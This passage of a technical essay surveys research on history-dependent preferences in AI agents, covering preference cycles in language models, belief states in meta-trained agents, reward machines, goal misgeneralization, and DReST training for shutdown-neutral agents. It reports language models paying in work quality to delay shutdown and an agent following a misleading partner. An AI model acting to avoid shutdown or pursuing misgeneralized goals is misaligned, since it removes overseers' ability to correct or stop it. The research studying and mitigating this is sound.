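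That is much better than chance, but it still allows many cycles. There are about 20.7 million ways to pick three outcomes from 500, so even a rate of 0.1% would mean about 20,000 cycles, and a trader needs only one to exploit the model. However, cycles are most likely among outcomes that a model rates almost equally, where it has the least reason to pay a fee to switch.

Mazeika and colleagues also inserted the questions into long software-engineering logs that had nothing to do with the options. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini barely changed. This suggests that a long context alone has little effect, but the check didn't test whether a record of the model's own trades would affect its answers.

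Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value intermediate states for what they lead to. They used 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two end states. For example, one starting state might lead to the good ending 70% of the time and the other 20% of the time. If the good ending is worth 10 and the bad one 0, a model that cares only about endings should value the starting states at 7 and 2. They fitted values of this kind to each model's preferences and found that the fit improved with scale.

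They then repeated the analysis with unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely. The fit became much worse, which they take as further evidence that models value some states as means to an end. This control shows that not just any probabilities would have fit well. But a model that had learned separately to approve of hard work and of promotions would also fit the realistic probabilities better. A sharper test would describe an unfamiliar world in which hard work does make promotion less likely, and check whether the model then values hard work less.

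The preferences that models stated to Mazeika and colleagues also don't fully predict what the models will do. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility just over 60% of the time.

Later work disputes how coherent the preferences are. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses "ladders", which are sets of statements that vary by degrees. If a model's preferences are coherent, each step up a ladder should win more comparisons against a fixed set of 30 other statements. Over 100 ladders, the smallest model scored 58.2% for coherence with reasoning on, while two larger ones scored 54.1% and 41.3% with it off. This suggests reasoning may matter more than size. By contrast, *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) found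 few violations of transitivity in ten of Meta's Llama models, and only in versions tuned for chat or instructions.

Intransitive answers could still come from random variation around a single ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this in seven open-weight models. Suppose a model has one score for each option and adds the same kind of noise to every score. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it should prefer A to C at least as strongly as it prefers A to B or B to C. The models violated this condition more than noise could explain, even with the wording and the order of the options fixed.

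The model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted allows noisier scores for some outcomes than for others, so it can violate the condition too. But it can't produce a cycle in which an agent usually chooses each option over the next. Chawla and colleagues give an example of such a cycle from OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, which had to choose whom a runaway car should kill. It chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly chose the old woman over the athlete.

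Chawla and colleagues propose that a model's answers often come from a mixture of several consistent rankings. Suppose a model has three equally likely rankings, which from best to worst are CBA, BAC and ACB. Across many conversations, it will choose B over A two-thirds of the time, and the same goes for C over B and A over C. Its average answers form a cycle even though each ranking is consistent.

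Whether this model would pay to go round in a circle depends on how often it switches between rankings. If it keeps one ranking for a whole episode, it will refuse at least one of the three trades, because no single ranking supports all of them. If it draws a new ranking for each offer and is always willing to pay the dollar for an option it ranks higher, it accepts each trade two-thirds of the time and completes the circle in about 30% of runs (8 in 27). Asking about each trade in a separate conversation gives the same pattern of answers in both cases.

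The mixture may also have less to do with values than the word "preferences" suggests. Chawla and colleagues found signs of several rankings even when they asked which of two cities had more people or which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Those rankings more plausibly reflect inconsistent beliefs or rules of thumb than values.

### A test within one episode

No published experiment seems to have charged a 2025 or 2026 language model a fee for each trade round a circle within one episode, so there are no losses to report, though a small experiment could easily have been missed. *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* argues that next-word predictors must have intransitive preferences and so are open to money pumps, but a theoretical argument can't show how large a fee any actual model would pay.

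Preference reversals are a promising starting point for an experiment. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a LessWrong post, reports 25,920 calls to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The models chose between a likely small prize and an unlikely large one, and separately set a selling price for each gamble. On a scale from 0% (choices and prices always agree) to 100% (they always conflict), the average was 48.4% at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. In most conflicts, the model chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one.

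A trader could try to exploit this. Suppose the model prices the riskier gamble at \$6 and the safer one at \$4, but prefers the safer one in a direct choice. It swaps the riskier gamble for the safer one, then sells the safer one for \$4. This leaves it with \$4 instead of a gamble it would not have sold for less than \$6. If it would also buy the riskier gamble back for \$6, it completes the circle and loses \$2 each time. But in the experiment, the model answered each question in a separate call, with no memory of the others. The paper lists a test within a single session as a next step.

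Such a test also needs a fee that the model prefers not to pay. Lopez Lira, in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, reports that language models in a simulated stock market follow their instructions even when this loses them money, and prefer more money only if the instructions tell them to. If a model is indifferent to money, paying \$3 to end up with A again doesn't leave it worse off by its own preferences. The tester can first offer the model a choice between A and A plus a dollar, and change the instructions if it doesn't reliably take the dollar.

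Within one episode, the context contains a record of the earlier trades. That record could help the model recognize the circle and refuse the last trade, or it could make the model more likely to accept simply because it has already accepted twice. To find out, the tester can make the last offer, A in exchange for C and \$1, under two histories. In the first, the model started with A and \$100 and reached C and \$98 through two paid swaps. In the second, it started with C and \$98. If the model accepts only in the second case, it is using its memory to avoid the circle, and its refusal in the first case is not evidence that its preferences are state-based.

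## Memory in reinforcement-learning agents: beliefs or goals?

In small reinforcement-learning tasks, a tester can often calculate exactly what an agent should believe after any history. This makes it much easier to match beliefs in a matched-state test than it is with language models, whose beliefs about an offer are hard to know.

### How a recurrent agent learns within an episode

Most of the agents in these experiments are recurrent neural networks. At each step, the network takes in its latest observation, action and reward, and combines them with a list of numbers called the hidden state, which it carries over from the step before:

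$$h_t = g_w(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the new input and $w$ stands for the network's weights. The network uses the hidden state $h_t$ to choose its next action. Its weights stay fixed once training ends, so anything it learns during a later episode has to be stored in the hidden state.

Meta-reinforcement learning trains such a network on many related tasks instead of one. Suppose each task is a two-armed bandit, a pair of slot machines whose odds the agent isn't told. The trainer draws new odds at the start of every episode, lets the agent play 20 rounds, and adjusts the weights to raise its average winnings. Always playing the same machine does poorly on average, so training favors weights that make the network try both machines, keep track of the results and settle on the better one.

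An optimal agent needs memory here because it can't see the odds, which are part of the state. The T-Maze, a standard memory test, is a simpler example. At the start of a corridor, the agent sees a sign showing whether the treasure is up or down at the far end. When it reaches the junction, its view is the same in both cases, so an agent without memory can only guess.

However, the agent doesn't need to remember its whole history. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, set out the standard result. Let $b(s) = P(s \mid h)$ be the agent's belief state after history $h$. The most reward it can expect after taking action $a$ depends on the history only through $b$, and Bayes' rule updates $b$ one step at a time:

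$$b'(s') \propto O(o' \mid s') \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

$T$ is the probability that the action moves the environment from $s$ to $s'$, and $O$ is the probability of observing $o'$ there. The old belief, the action and the new observation are enough to calculate the new belief, so the agent can forget everything else. (If the reward itself depended on earlier events, it would have to remember those too.)

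In meta-reinforcement learning, the hidden part of the state is the task. *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual model, a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, which adds the agent's beliefs about the task to the state. An optimal agent can then choose its actions from this larger state alone.

### Different histories, same belief

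Suppose a slot machine pays out with an unknown but fixed probability, and the agent initially considers every probability equally likely. Statisticians write this uniform prior as Beta(1,1). Each win adds one to the first number and each loss adds one to the second. The agent's estimated chance of winning the next play is the first number divided by their sum.

| Plays so far | Win, win, loss | Loss, win, win |
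|---|---|---|
| 0 | Beta(1,1), mean 0.50 | Beta(1,1), mean 0.50 |
| 1 | Beta(2,1), mean 0.67 | Beta(1,2), mean 0.33 |
| 2 | Beta(3,1), mean 0.75 | Beta(2,2), mean 0.50 |
| 3 | Beta(3,2), mean 0.60 | Beta(3,2), mean 0.60 |

Now the tester offers one last play, on this machine or on another known to pay out 55% of the time. An agent that tracks its beliefs chooses the first machine after both histories, because 0.60 is greater than 0.55. An agent that stays after a win and switches after a loss chooses the first machine after loss-win-win but the other machine after win-win-loss.

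Histories are belief-equivalent if they lead to the same belief state. For agents with memory, the natural matched-state test compares choices after belief-equivalent histories.

Whether two histories are belief-equivalent depends on the tasks the agent has learned to expect. Suppose the machine is either generous, paying out 80% of the time, or stingy, paying out 20% of the time. It is equally likely to start in either condition and has a 10% chance of switching after each play. Because it can switch, recent results are more informative than old ones. The chance of winning the next play is about 53% after win-win-loss and 66% after loss-win-win, so a perfect belief tracker takes the 55% machine after win-win-loss and stays with the original machine after loss-win-win. The agent that only reacts to its last result makes the same choices. A tester who assumed fixed odds would mistake these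 choices for evidence of a history-dependent preference.

Even with the right odds, an agent will leave for the 55% machine if it tracks those odds imprecisely and estimates 0.54 instead of 0.60 after a loss. As in the path-reversal test, the tester can rule out small mistakes by making them lose more reward, for instance by offering a machine that pays out only 30% of the time.

### Comparing trained agents with ideal ones

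In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) compared trained networks with Bayes-optimal agents, which update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and act as well as those beliefs allow. They used 14 tasks simple enough to calculate the optimal behavior. In ten, the agent predicted the next observation, such as the toss of a coin with an unknown bias. The other four were two-armed bandits, where the agent also had to decide how much to explore. Each episode lasted 20 steps, and they trained ten networks per task from different random starting weights.

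They first compared the behavior of the trained networks with that of the Bayes-optimal agents. In the prediction tasks, they gave both the same observations and measured how much their predicted probabilities differed at each step. In the bandit tasks, they compared average rewards, because more than one policy can be optimal. The trained networks were virtually indistinguishable from the Bayes-optimal agents by both measures. Simpler networks that saw only a short window of recent steps did much worse.

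Comparing rewards could miss some history-dependent preferences, though. If both machines have the same record of wins and losses, the agent loses nothing by choosing either. An agent that always broke such ties in favor of the machine it had played last would earn as much as any other optimal agent. To detect this preference, a tester would have to look at the agent's choices when the two machines are equally good.

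Mikulik and colleagues then compared the networks' memories with that of an optimal agent. To play a pair of win-or-lose machines optimally, an agent needs to remember only four numbers, the wins and losses on each machine. The networks trained on bandits had 512 numbers in memory. The researchers ran a network and the optimal agent through the same sequence of actions and rewards, and trained a small network to translate one system's memory into the other's. They measured how closely the translated memory matched the real one, and whether the second system produced the right outputs when it used it. If both errors are small, the second system can simulate the first. If this works in both directions, the two systems carry out equivalent computations.

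The Bayes-optimal agents simulated the trained networks very well, but the networks did not always simulate the Bayes-optimal agents accurately. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks remember distinctions that don't matter for the task. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give a Bayes-optimal coin predictor the same counts, but they might leave a network in two different hidden states. The counts would then not be enough to determine which hidden state to translate them into. The researchers did not test this pair, but they point out that training gives a network no explicit incentive to merge the two states.

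A network can therefore act as if its memory contained only its beliefs, even though the memory also contains the order of events. That order could start to influence the network's actions after further training or in an unfamiliar situation.

Finding a belief in an agent's memory also doesn't prove that the agent uses it. In the bandit tasks, the researchers could decode beliefs fairly accurately even from the memories of untrained networks. They think this is because a large random network tends to enter a different hidden state after each history, which leaves enough information for an observer to work out the belief.

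### Beliefs in larger tasks and newer agents

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst looked for beliefs in agents trained on mazes and on a mountain hike where the agent sees only a noisy reading of its altitude. They measured how many bits of information the agent's hidden state contained about the correct belief. In a T-Maze with a corridor of length 50, the maximum possible was 6.67 bits, and the best agents reached about 6.5. Agents with more of this information tended to earn more reward, with a correlation of 0.82 in this maze and between 0.53 and 0.60 in the other environments.

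They also added distractions, which were randomly drifting numbers that the agent could observe but that had no effect on its reward. During training, the hidden state came to contain less information about the distractions and more about the maze. Both trends continued long after the agent had reached the optimal policy. This suggests that training on rewards tends to remove useless facts from memory, including who began a bridge if that doesn't affect the reward. But with four distractions, the hidden state still held more bits about them than about the maze, because the distractions varied so much.

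Transformers, the networks behind most language models, don't need to carry a hidden state forward because they can look back at the whole context at every step. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports that they form belief states anyway. The researchers trained transformers to predict symbols generated by a hidden process. If the process has three hidden states, each possible belief about the current state is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs of an ideal predictor form a fractal pattern. The researchers found a very similar pattern in a two-dimensional projection of the residual stream, the numbers that each layer reads and adds to. The transformers learned only to predict, without rewards, so the result is about beliefs and not preferences.

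In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) repeated the 2020 simulation test of recurrent agents on a wider range of tasks. Standard agents still earned close to the optimal reward on most tasks, but their memories did not closely match the ideal belief states. On the hardest tasks, their behavior also fell short of optimal.

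One of these was the "oracle bandit", in which one of ten arms gives a reward of 5 and the other nine give 1. An eleventh arm gives no more than 1, but the amount reveals which arm is the good one, so a reward of 0.3, for example, means arm 3. The standard agents learned to pull the eleventh arm first but then did not consistently use the information. This was more likely because they had not learned to read the signal reliably than because they preferred the other arms, since they were giving up a reward of 5 for a reward of 1. Someone who saw only their later choices, though, might infer such a preference.

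Kuo and colleagues also trained agents whose memory learns only to predict the next observation and reward. A separate network chooses actions using a compact summary from that memory. These agents solved the oracle bandit, and their summaries were closer to the ideal beliefs. They also coped better with changes to a task. In one task, the agent gives up reward to get noisy clues about which of two doors hides a tiger that can move between them. When the researchers made the clues more reliable than in training, the new agents lost about 16 points per episode and the standard ones about 26.

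This design makes matched-state tests easier to interpret. The network that chooses actions receives no information about the past except the summary, so two histories that produce the same summary give the agent the same probability of taking each action. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) proposes a similar separation for a type of recurrent network called RWKV. The part that chooses actions receives an explicit estimate and a measure of the estimate's uncertainty instead of the raw hidden state.

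The part of the memory labeled "uncertainty" may not measure uncertainty accurately. *Bayesian Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Laplace Variational Recurrent Networks* (2025) finds that the memories of standard meta-trained agents produce overconfident estimates. An agent that is too sure of its early conclusions might be slow to abandon them, and a tester could mistake this for an attachment to its first choice.

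### An agent that followed a misleading partner

Beliefs are harder to separate from preferences when an agent has to learn in each episode which goal earns reward. Its memory might hold either the belief that visiting the red sphere and then the blue one will earn reward, or the goal of visiting them in that order. As long as the belief is correct, both lead to the same actions.

In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues trained an agent of this kind in a simulated 3D world. The agent must visit colored spheres in the right order, which changes every episode. It earns a point for each correct sphere and loses one for each wrong sphere, and it can see these rewards. With five spheres, a random guess at the order is right 1 time in 12. For part of each episode, the agent can usually watch a partner, a bot that already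 knows the order. The agent learned to follow the partner, remember the order and keep to it after the partner disappeared.

The agent's partners in training were nearly perfect, but Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, tested the trained agent with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent kept following the anti-expert despite repeated penalties, and did far worse than if it had moved at random. It still found its way around obstacles competently. Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend.

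They describe the agent's goal as imitating the demonstration. But they define behavior as consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing the corresponding task well, whether or not the agent represents the goal internally. Their description therefore leaves open whether the agent's memory held a goal or a mistaken belief.

An unintended goal also need not depend on history. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to collect apples while monsters chased it. The training episodes were so short that monsters were almost always around. In longer episodes, the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples even after it had destroyed all the monsters, which made the shields useless. It could see the whole grid, so a preference for having shields, regardless of the past, is enough to explain this behavior.

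The same is true of the sphere agent while its partner is present, because a preference for going where the partner goes depends only on the present. Cases in which the partner changes or leaves are more revealing. In one test, Bhoopchand and colleagues had the partner demonstrate a correct route for 900 steps and then an incorrect one. The agent followed the partner onto the incorrect route, although it had already earned rewards on the correct one. When the partner demonstrated an incorrect route and then disappeared, the agent continued to follow that route alone. This choice was history-dependent because the agent's route depended on what it had seen earlier.

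### Mistaken belief or remembered goal?

Let $\theta$ be the order that earns reward in this episode, and $R_\theta(a)$ the reward from action $a$ if $\theta$ is the correct order. An agent that cares only about reward and relies on its beliefs about the order maximizes

$$\sum_\theta P(\theta \mid h)\, R_\theta(a)$$

where $h$ is its history. An agent whose memory sets its goal instead maximizes

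$$R_{g(h)}(a)$$

where $g(h)$ is the order its partner demonstrated. If partners in training are always right, then $P(\theta = g(h) \mid h) = 1$ after a demonstration, and the two formulas recommend the same actions. The training reward therefore can't favor either kind of agent over the other.

The penalties might seem to rule out a mistaken belief. Suppose the agent initially thinks that one partner in a million is misleading. Suppose it accidentally enters a wrong sphere 5% of the time when it follows a good partner, and always gets a penalty when it follows a misleading one. Each penalty then multiplies the odds that the partner is misleading by 20. After five penalties in a row, those odds are 3.2 to 1. An agent that had these beliefs and wanted reward would soon stop following its partner.

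But an agent that has never met a misleading partner may treat one as impossible, and Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero. More likely, the network never learned to treat penalties as evidence about its partner, because in training they never were. The finding that meta-trained agents behave almost Bayes-optimally applies to the kinds of tasks they trained on, not to a first encounter with a misleading partner. Bhoopchand and colleagues found a neuron in the agent's memory that became active whenever the agent entered a sphere, whether or not the sphere earned a reward. This fits the idea that the agent ignored its penalties, although other neurons may have recorded them.

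The agent may also have memorized a sequence of movements without expecting a reward or having the route as a goal. Bhoopchand and colleagues say they can't tell whether it remembers a path through the world or the order of the spheres. They suggest moving the spheres when the partner disappears. If the agent still visits them in the demonstrated order, it has remembered the order and not just a path. But it could do this either because it expects a reward or because the order has become its goal.

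The agent's reward estimates could help distinguish these explanations. One part of the network learns to estimate future reward, using the same memory as the part that chooses actions. A mistaken belief is the more likely explanation if the estimate stays high as the penalties add up, but becomes less likely if the estimate falls and the agent follows the wrong route anyway. This evidence would be suggestive at best, because the estimates were also learned with good partners and may be unreliable with bad ones.

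Changing the memory directly would be a more decisive test. The tester would look for the part of the hidden state that represents which order earns reward, change it to represent another order, and leave the record of the demonstration unchanged. The agent's reward estimates should then change to match. If the agent switches to the new order, its earlier choice depended on a belief. If it keeps to the demonstrated order while its estimates predict penalties, its memory of the demonstration is acting as a goal or a habit. However, the demonstrated order and the correct order were always the same in training, so the network may not represent them separately.

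The tester could avoid this problem by training a new agent with partners that are sometimes wrong, which Bhoopchand and colleagues recommend as a remedy for the original problem. The agent would then have a reason to learn from penalties, and the tester could construct belief-equivalent histories. In one history, a partner demonstrates order A and disappears, and the agent discovers by trial that A fails and B earns reward. In the other, the agent never sees a partner but discovers the same facts. In both cases, it should be certain that B is correct. An agent that relies on its beliefs follows B after both histories, whereas one that takes its goal from its partner returns to A after the history with the demonstration.

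Passing this test would be weak evidence about the original agent, because the new training penalizes blind following. Failing it would be more informative, especially if the agent's reward estimates showed that it expected A to be penalized. The agent would then be giving up reward to follow its partner's order, even though it had learned in training that partners can be wrong.

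## Agents trained on rewards that depend on history

The agents in the last section needed memory because they couldn't see an important fact, such as the odds of a slot machine. An agent that sees the whole state and earns a Markov reward doesn't need memory. In the standard setting, with finitely many states and actions and discounted rewards, at least one optimal policy chooses actions from the current state alone.

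To see why, let $V^*(s)$ be the most reward the agent can expect to earn from state $s$ onward:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on how the agent reached $s$, so an action that attains the maximum is optimal after every history that ends in $s$. An agent with memory can do equally well but no better. A designer who wants the past to matter to such an agent has to change the reward.

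### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel and colleagues (2021) considered three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories. For each, they found tasks that no Markov reward can express.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* discusses an example with two states and two policies. Both policies keep the agent in the first state forever and differ only in what it would do in the second. A designer might prefer one of them, as one might prefer a robot that would brake if it ever reached a ledge. But no Markov reward can rank one policy above the other, and neither can a reward that depends on the whole history, because both policies produce the same histories and so earn the same rewards.

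Other tasks are out of reach because they depend on the past. Suppose an agent walks back and forth between two rooms joined by a red door and a blue door. The designer wants it to stick to one color but doesn't mind which. If the agent uses door $x$ in the first room and door $y$ in the second, a Markov reward gives it a total of

$$V(x,y) = \frac{r_1(x) + \gamma\, r_2(y)}{1-\gamma^2}$$

and so

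$$V(\text{red},\text{red}) + V(\text{blue},\text{blue}) = V(\text{red},\text{blue}) + V(\text{blue},\text{red})$$

The two consistent policies can't both earn more than the two mixed ones, because then the left side would be larger than the right. A reward that depends on history can favor both consistent policies by giving a point whenever the agent uses the same color as last time.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out that Abel and colleagues' counterexamples don't show a designer which tasks can safely be written as Markov rewards. It works out general conditions for three classes of tasks, including risk-sensitive ones.

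### Reward machines

A reward machine adds the missing memory. It is a finite automaton that is always at one of several nodes. When a relevant event happens, the machine moves to another node or stays where it is, and pays a reward. Here is one for a robot that has to fetch coffee and then deliver it to an office:

| Current node | Event | Next node | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee yet | Robot reaches the coffee machine | Has coffee | 0 |
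| No coffee yet | Robot reaches the office | No coffee yet | 0 |
| Has coffee | Robot reaches the coffee machine | Has coffee | 0 |
| Has coffee | Robot reaches the office | Delivered | 1 |
| Delivered | Any | Delivered | 0 |

If the robot visits the office, then the coffee machine, then the office again, it receives rewards of 0, 0 and 1. The two office visits earn different rewards even though the robot is in the same place.

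*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) uses a longer example. A miner has to find equipment, then ore, then a market, where gold earns a reward of 1 and platinum 1.1. Stepping into a trap ends the episode with no reward. The reward machine has separate nodes for "found gold" and "found platinum" because the reward at the market depends on which one the miner found.

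Like the extra bit in Thiébaux and colleagues' example, the machine's current node makes the reward Markov again once it is part of the agent's state. A version of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state, takes advantage of this by keeping separate estimates for every node. When the robot crosses the hall without coffee, the algorithm also calculates what the same step would have earned with coffee, so it updates its estimates for every node at once. (Corazza and colleagues extend this method to noisy rewards and to agents that have to infer the machine for themselves.)

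A three-square corridor shows how much tracking the node helps a robot deliver coffee. The coffee machine is at the left end, the office is at the right, and the robot starts in the middle. A robot that tracks the node goes left, then right twice, and delivers the coffee in three steps. A robot that sees only which square it is on has to follow the same rule in the middle whether or not it has coffee. It never reaches the office if it always goes left from there, and it never gets coffee if it always goes right. Although its reward depends on the past, the best policy available to it is random and has no memory. It tosses a fair coin each time it is in the middle, and takes seven steps on average to deliver the coffee.

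### Paying less for a length already chosen

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, use this effect deliberately to try to train agents that don't resist being shut down. An agent that prefers longer trajectories might try to prevent its shutdown, while one that prefers shorter trajectories might misbehave to cause it. They therefore aim for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. Such an agent ranks trajectories of the same length but has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, so its preferences are incomplete, like those of the agent with the egg and the album. Thornley and colleagues say an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

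Their reward is called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent plays the same small gridworld many times in a row. Each run is a mini-episode and the whole series a meta-episode, and the agent can't tell one mini-episode from another. In the $i$-th, a coin of value $c$ earns

$$\lambda^{\,N-\frac{i-1}{k}} \cdot \frac{c}{m}$$

Here $N$ is the number of earlier mini-episodes in the series with the same length as the current mini-episode, $k$ is the number of available lengths, and $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing by $m$, the most the agent could collect in a mini-episode of this length, makes the best short mini-episode worth as much as the best long one.

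Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.9, there are two lengths and two mini-episodes, and the agent always collects as much as it can. The first mini-episode earns 1. The second earns $0.9^{0.5} \approx 0.949$ if it has the same length as the first and $0.9^{-0.5} \approx 1.054$ if it doesn't. An agent that remembered its first choice would switch and earn 2.054 in total. An agent without memory can't switch on purpose. If it always chooses the same length, it earns 1.949. Its highest expected total is 2.001, which comes from choosing each length half the time.

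Thornley and colleagues offer a proof that, for any meta-episode with more than one mini-episode, every policy with the highest expected return chooses evenly between lengths and collects as much as possible at each. This seems too strong for long meta-episodes. If the agent chooses one of two lengths with probability $p$, its expected reward after $n$ earlier mini-episodes is

$$\lambda^{-n/2}\Big[\,p\,(1-p+\lambda p)^n + (1-p)\,\big(p+\lambda(1-p)\big)^n\Big]$$

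With $\lambda = 0.9$ and 64 mini-episodes, the values used in the experiment, these rewards add up to 66.9 for an even split and 67.6 for a 30–70 split, because the reward for choosing the rarer length is so large late in the series. With 32 mini-episodes, the even split has the higher total, 32.7 compared with 30.6. The difference at 64 is only about 1%, and the trained agents still ended up close to an even split.

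In the main gridworld, a run lasts four steps unless the agent enters a square with a button, which adds four more. The best coin it can reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. The agent sees its position, which coins remain and whether the button is still there. Thornley and colleagues score its policy in two ways. Neutrality measures how random the choice of length is, in bits:

$$-\sum_l P(L=l)\,\log_2 P(L=l)$$

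With two lengths it runs from 0, if the agent always chooses the same one, to 1 for an even split. Usefulness is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose:

$$\sum_l P(L=l)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[C \mid L=l]}{\max \mathbb{E}[C \mid L=l]}$$

where $C$ is the discounted value of its coins.

Ten agents trained with DReST averaged 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness. Ten agents trained with a reward equal to each coin's value averaged 0.20 for neutrality and 0.94 for usefulness, and nearly always pressed the button.

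For harder tasks, designers may not know $m$. In another gridworld, Thornley and colleagues left $m$ out, kept one coin's value at 1 and varied the other's. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 when the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. This is a lenient standard, because an agent that chose one length 89% of the time would score about 0.5.

### Larger agents and language models

These agents learned a separate rule for every situation in a single gridworld, so they had no opportunity to generalize. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 others, using two common training algorithms, PPO and A2C. A later version of the paper adds results for two small open-weight language models, which the table shows before and after DReST training.

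| Agent | Neutrality without DReST | Neutrality with DReST | Usefulness without DReST | Usefulness with DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained with PPO | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Network trained with A2C | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The networks trained without DReST were more useful in the gridworlds they had trained on but less useful in new ones. Cullen and colleagues suspect that acting at random kept the DReST networks from overfitting to their training gridworlds.

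The language models chose between courses of action described in a prompt. In one prompt, the model has to write a policy memo and can choose between two runs of 40,000 steps, which produce memos scoring 7 and 6, and two runs of 60,000 steps, which produce memos scoring 10 and 8. Before training, Qwen gave the longer runs a probability of 99.5% on average. Afterward it gave them 49%, and it almost never chose the lower-scoring memo for either run length. A model whose preferences depended only on the score would always choose the 10. Indifference between two particular outcomes also doesn't explain an even split that persists across many prompts with different scores. The pattern fits a gap in the model's preferences, or a learned rule to find the best option of each length and pick one at random.

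A separate test went beyond the training. Each prompt let the model change the chance of an early shutdown by accepting a lower score for its work. For example, a speech would score 4 if shutdown came early, which had a 60% chance, and 9 if it came late. The model could take an action that lowered the chance of early shutdown to 30%, but the speech would then score 3 or 8. The action raises the expected score from 6.0 to 6.5, although it lowers the score by one point whether shutdown comes early or late. Thornley and colleagues argue that a neutral agent should refuse, because someone who is content to toss a coin has no reason to give something up to bias it.

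DReST training reduced the average probability of taking such actions from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. The ideal is zero, but the share of prompts on which such an action was the most likely answer fell from more than half to under 1% for both models. Controls make the result more convincing for Qwen than for Llama. Qwen still favored changing the shutdown time when this improved its work at every length, as the theory predicts. Llama became reluctant to change it even then, so it may have learned a cruder rule of leaving shutdown times alone.

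### The cost of ignoring length

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that neutrality makes agents perform worse. The usefulness measure compares an agent only with others that chose the same run length, so it leaves out what the agent loses by choosing a short run. He compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail, they will be richer if they don't pay their taxes. This reasoning fails because not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, the neutral agent does its best with the time it has but overlooks that it could get more time.

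Suppose a short run offers 2 coins and a long one offers 4. An agent that chooses each equally often averages 3 coins, while one that always presses the button to get the long run averages 4. If the long run offered 100 coins, the averages would be 51 and 100. Thorstad notes that the number of coins lost this way has no upper limit. With two lengths, though, an agent that splits its choices evenly never loses more than half of the coins it could have had.

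Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure departs from the ordinary meaning of "useful". They expect neutrality to reduce ordinary usefulness less in the real world, where an agent can't simply choose how long it will run. There, a neutral agent should pursue its goals as if it couldn't affect its chances of shutdown. They haven't tested whether agents trained this way remain useful in the ordinary sense yet. Thorstad's objection therefore seems right about the gridworlds, and it is unknown how much usefulness neutrality would sacrifice elsewhere.

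Thorstad also questions whether agents need this training at all. An earlier theorem by Thornley, which implies that many agents will resist shutdown, assumes that an agent doesn't care whether its history includes an attempt to tamper with its shutdown button. But an agent that respects people's wishes might care. It could prefer a history in which it complied with a request to stop to one in which it tampered with the button instead, even if everything afterward were the same. Thorstad's argument shows that this history-dependent preference would help, but not that training would reliably produce it.

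### A reward with a memory and an agent without one

Suppose a tester runs a matched-state test on one of the trained gridworld agents, comparing a history in which the agent's last ten runs were short with one in which they were long. The agent receives no record of either history, so it presses the button with the same probability after both, and $\Delta$ is zero. The tester can't conclude that the agent's training reward ignored the past, because that reward depended on the choices that differ between the two histories.

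A $\Delta$ of zero doesn't show that the agent ranks final states by their coins either. Within each length it reliably takes the better coin, yet it ends half its runs with the coin worth 2 when it could have had the one worth 3. If the final state includes the time that has passed, a tester could say that the agent values a coin worth 2 early and a coin worth 3 late equally. To check this, the tester can raise the value of the later coin without retraining the agent. If the agent was indifferent between the two, it should now always press the button.

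The tester should also find out what the agent could remember. If the designers had shown the agent a count of its earlier choices during training, the same reward would have favored using that count, as in the example with two mini-episodes, and the agent would have made history-dependent choices. With a language model, the tester can add a record of earlier runs to the prompt and see whether the model compensates for them. If it does, the record affects its choice. If it ignores the record, the result is harder to interpret, because DReST training never gave the model such a record or a reason to use one.

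## How option order and wording change language-model choices

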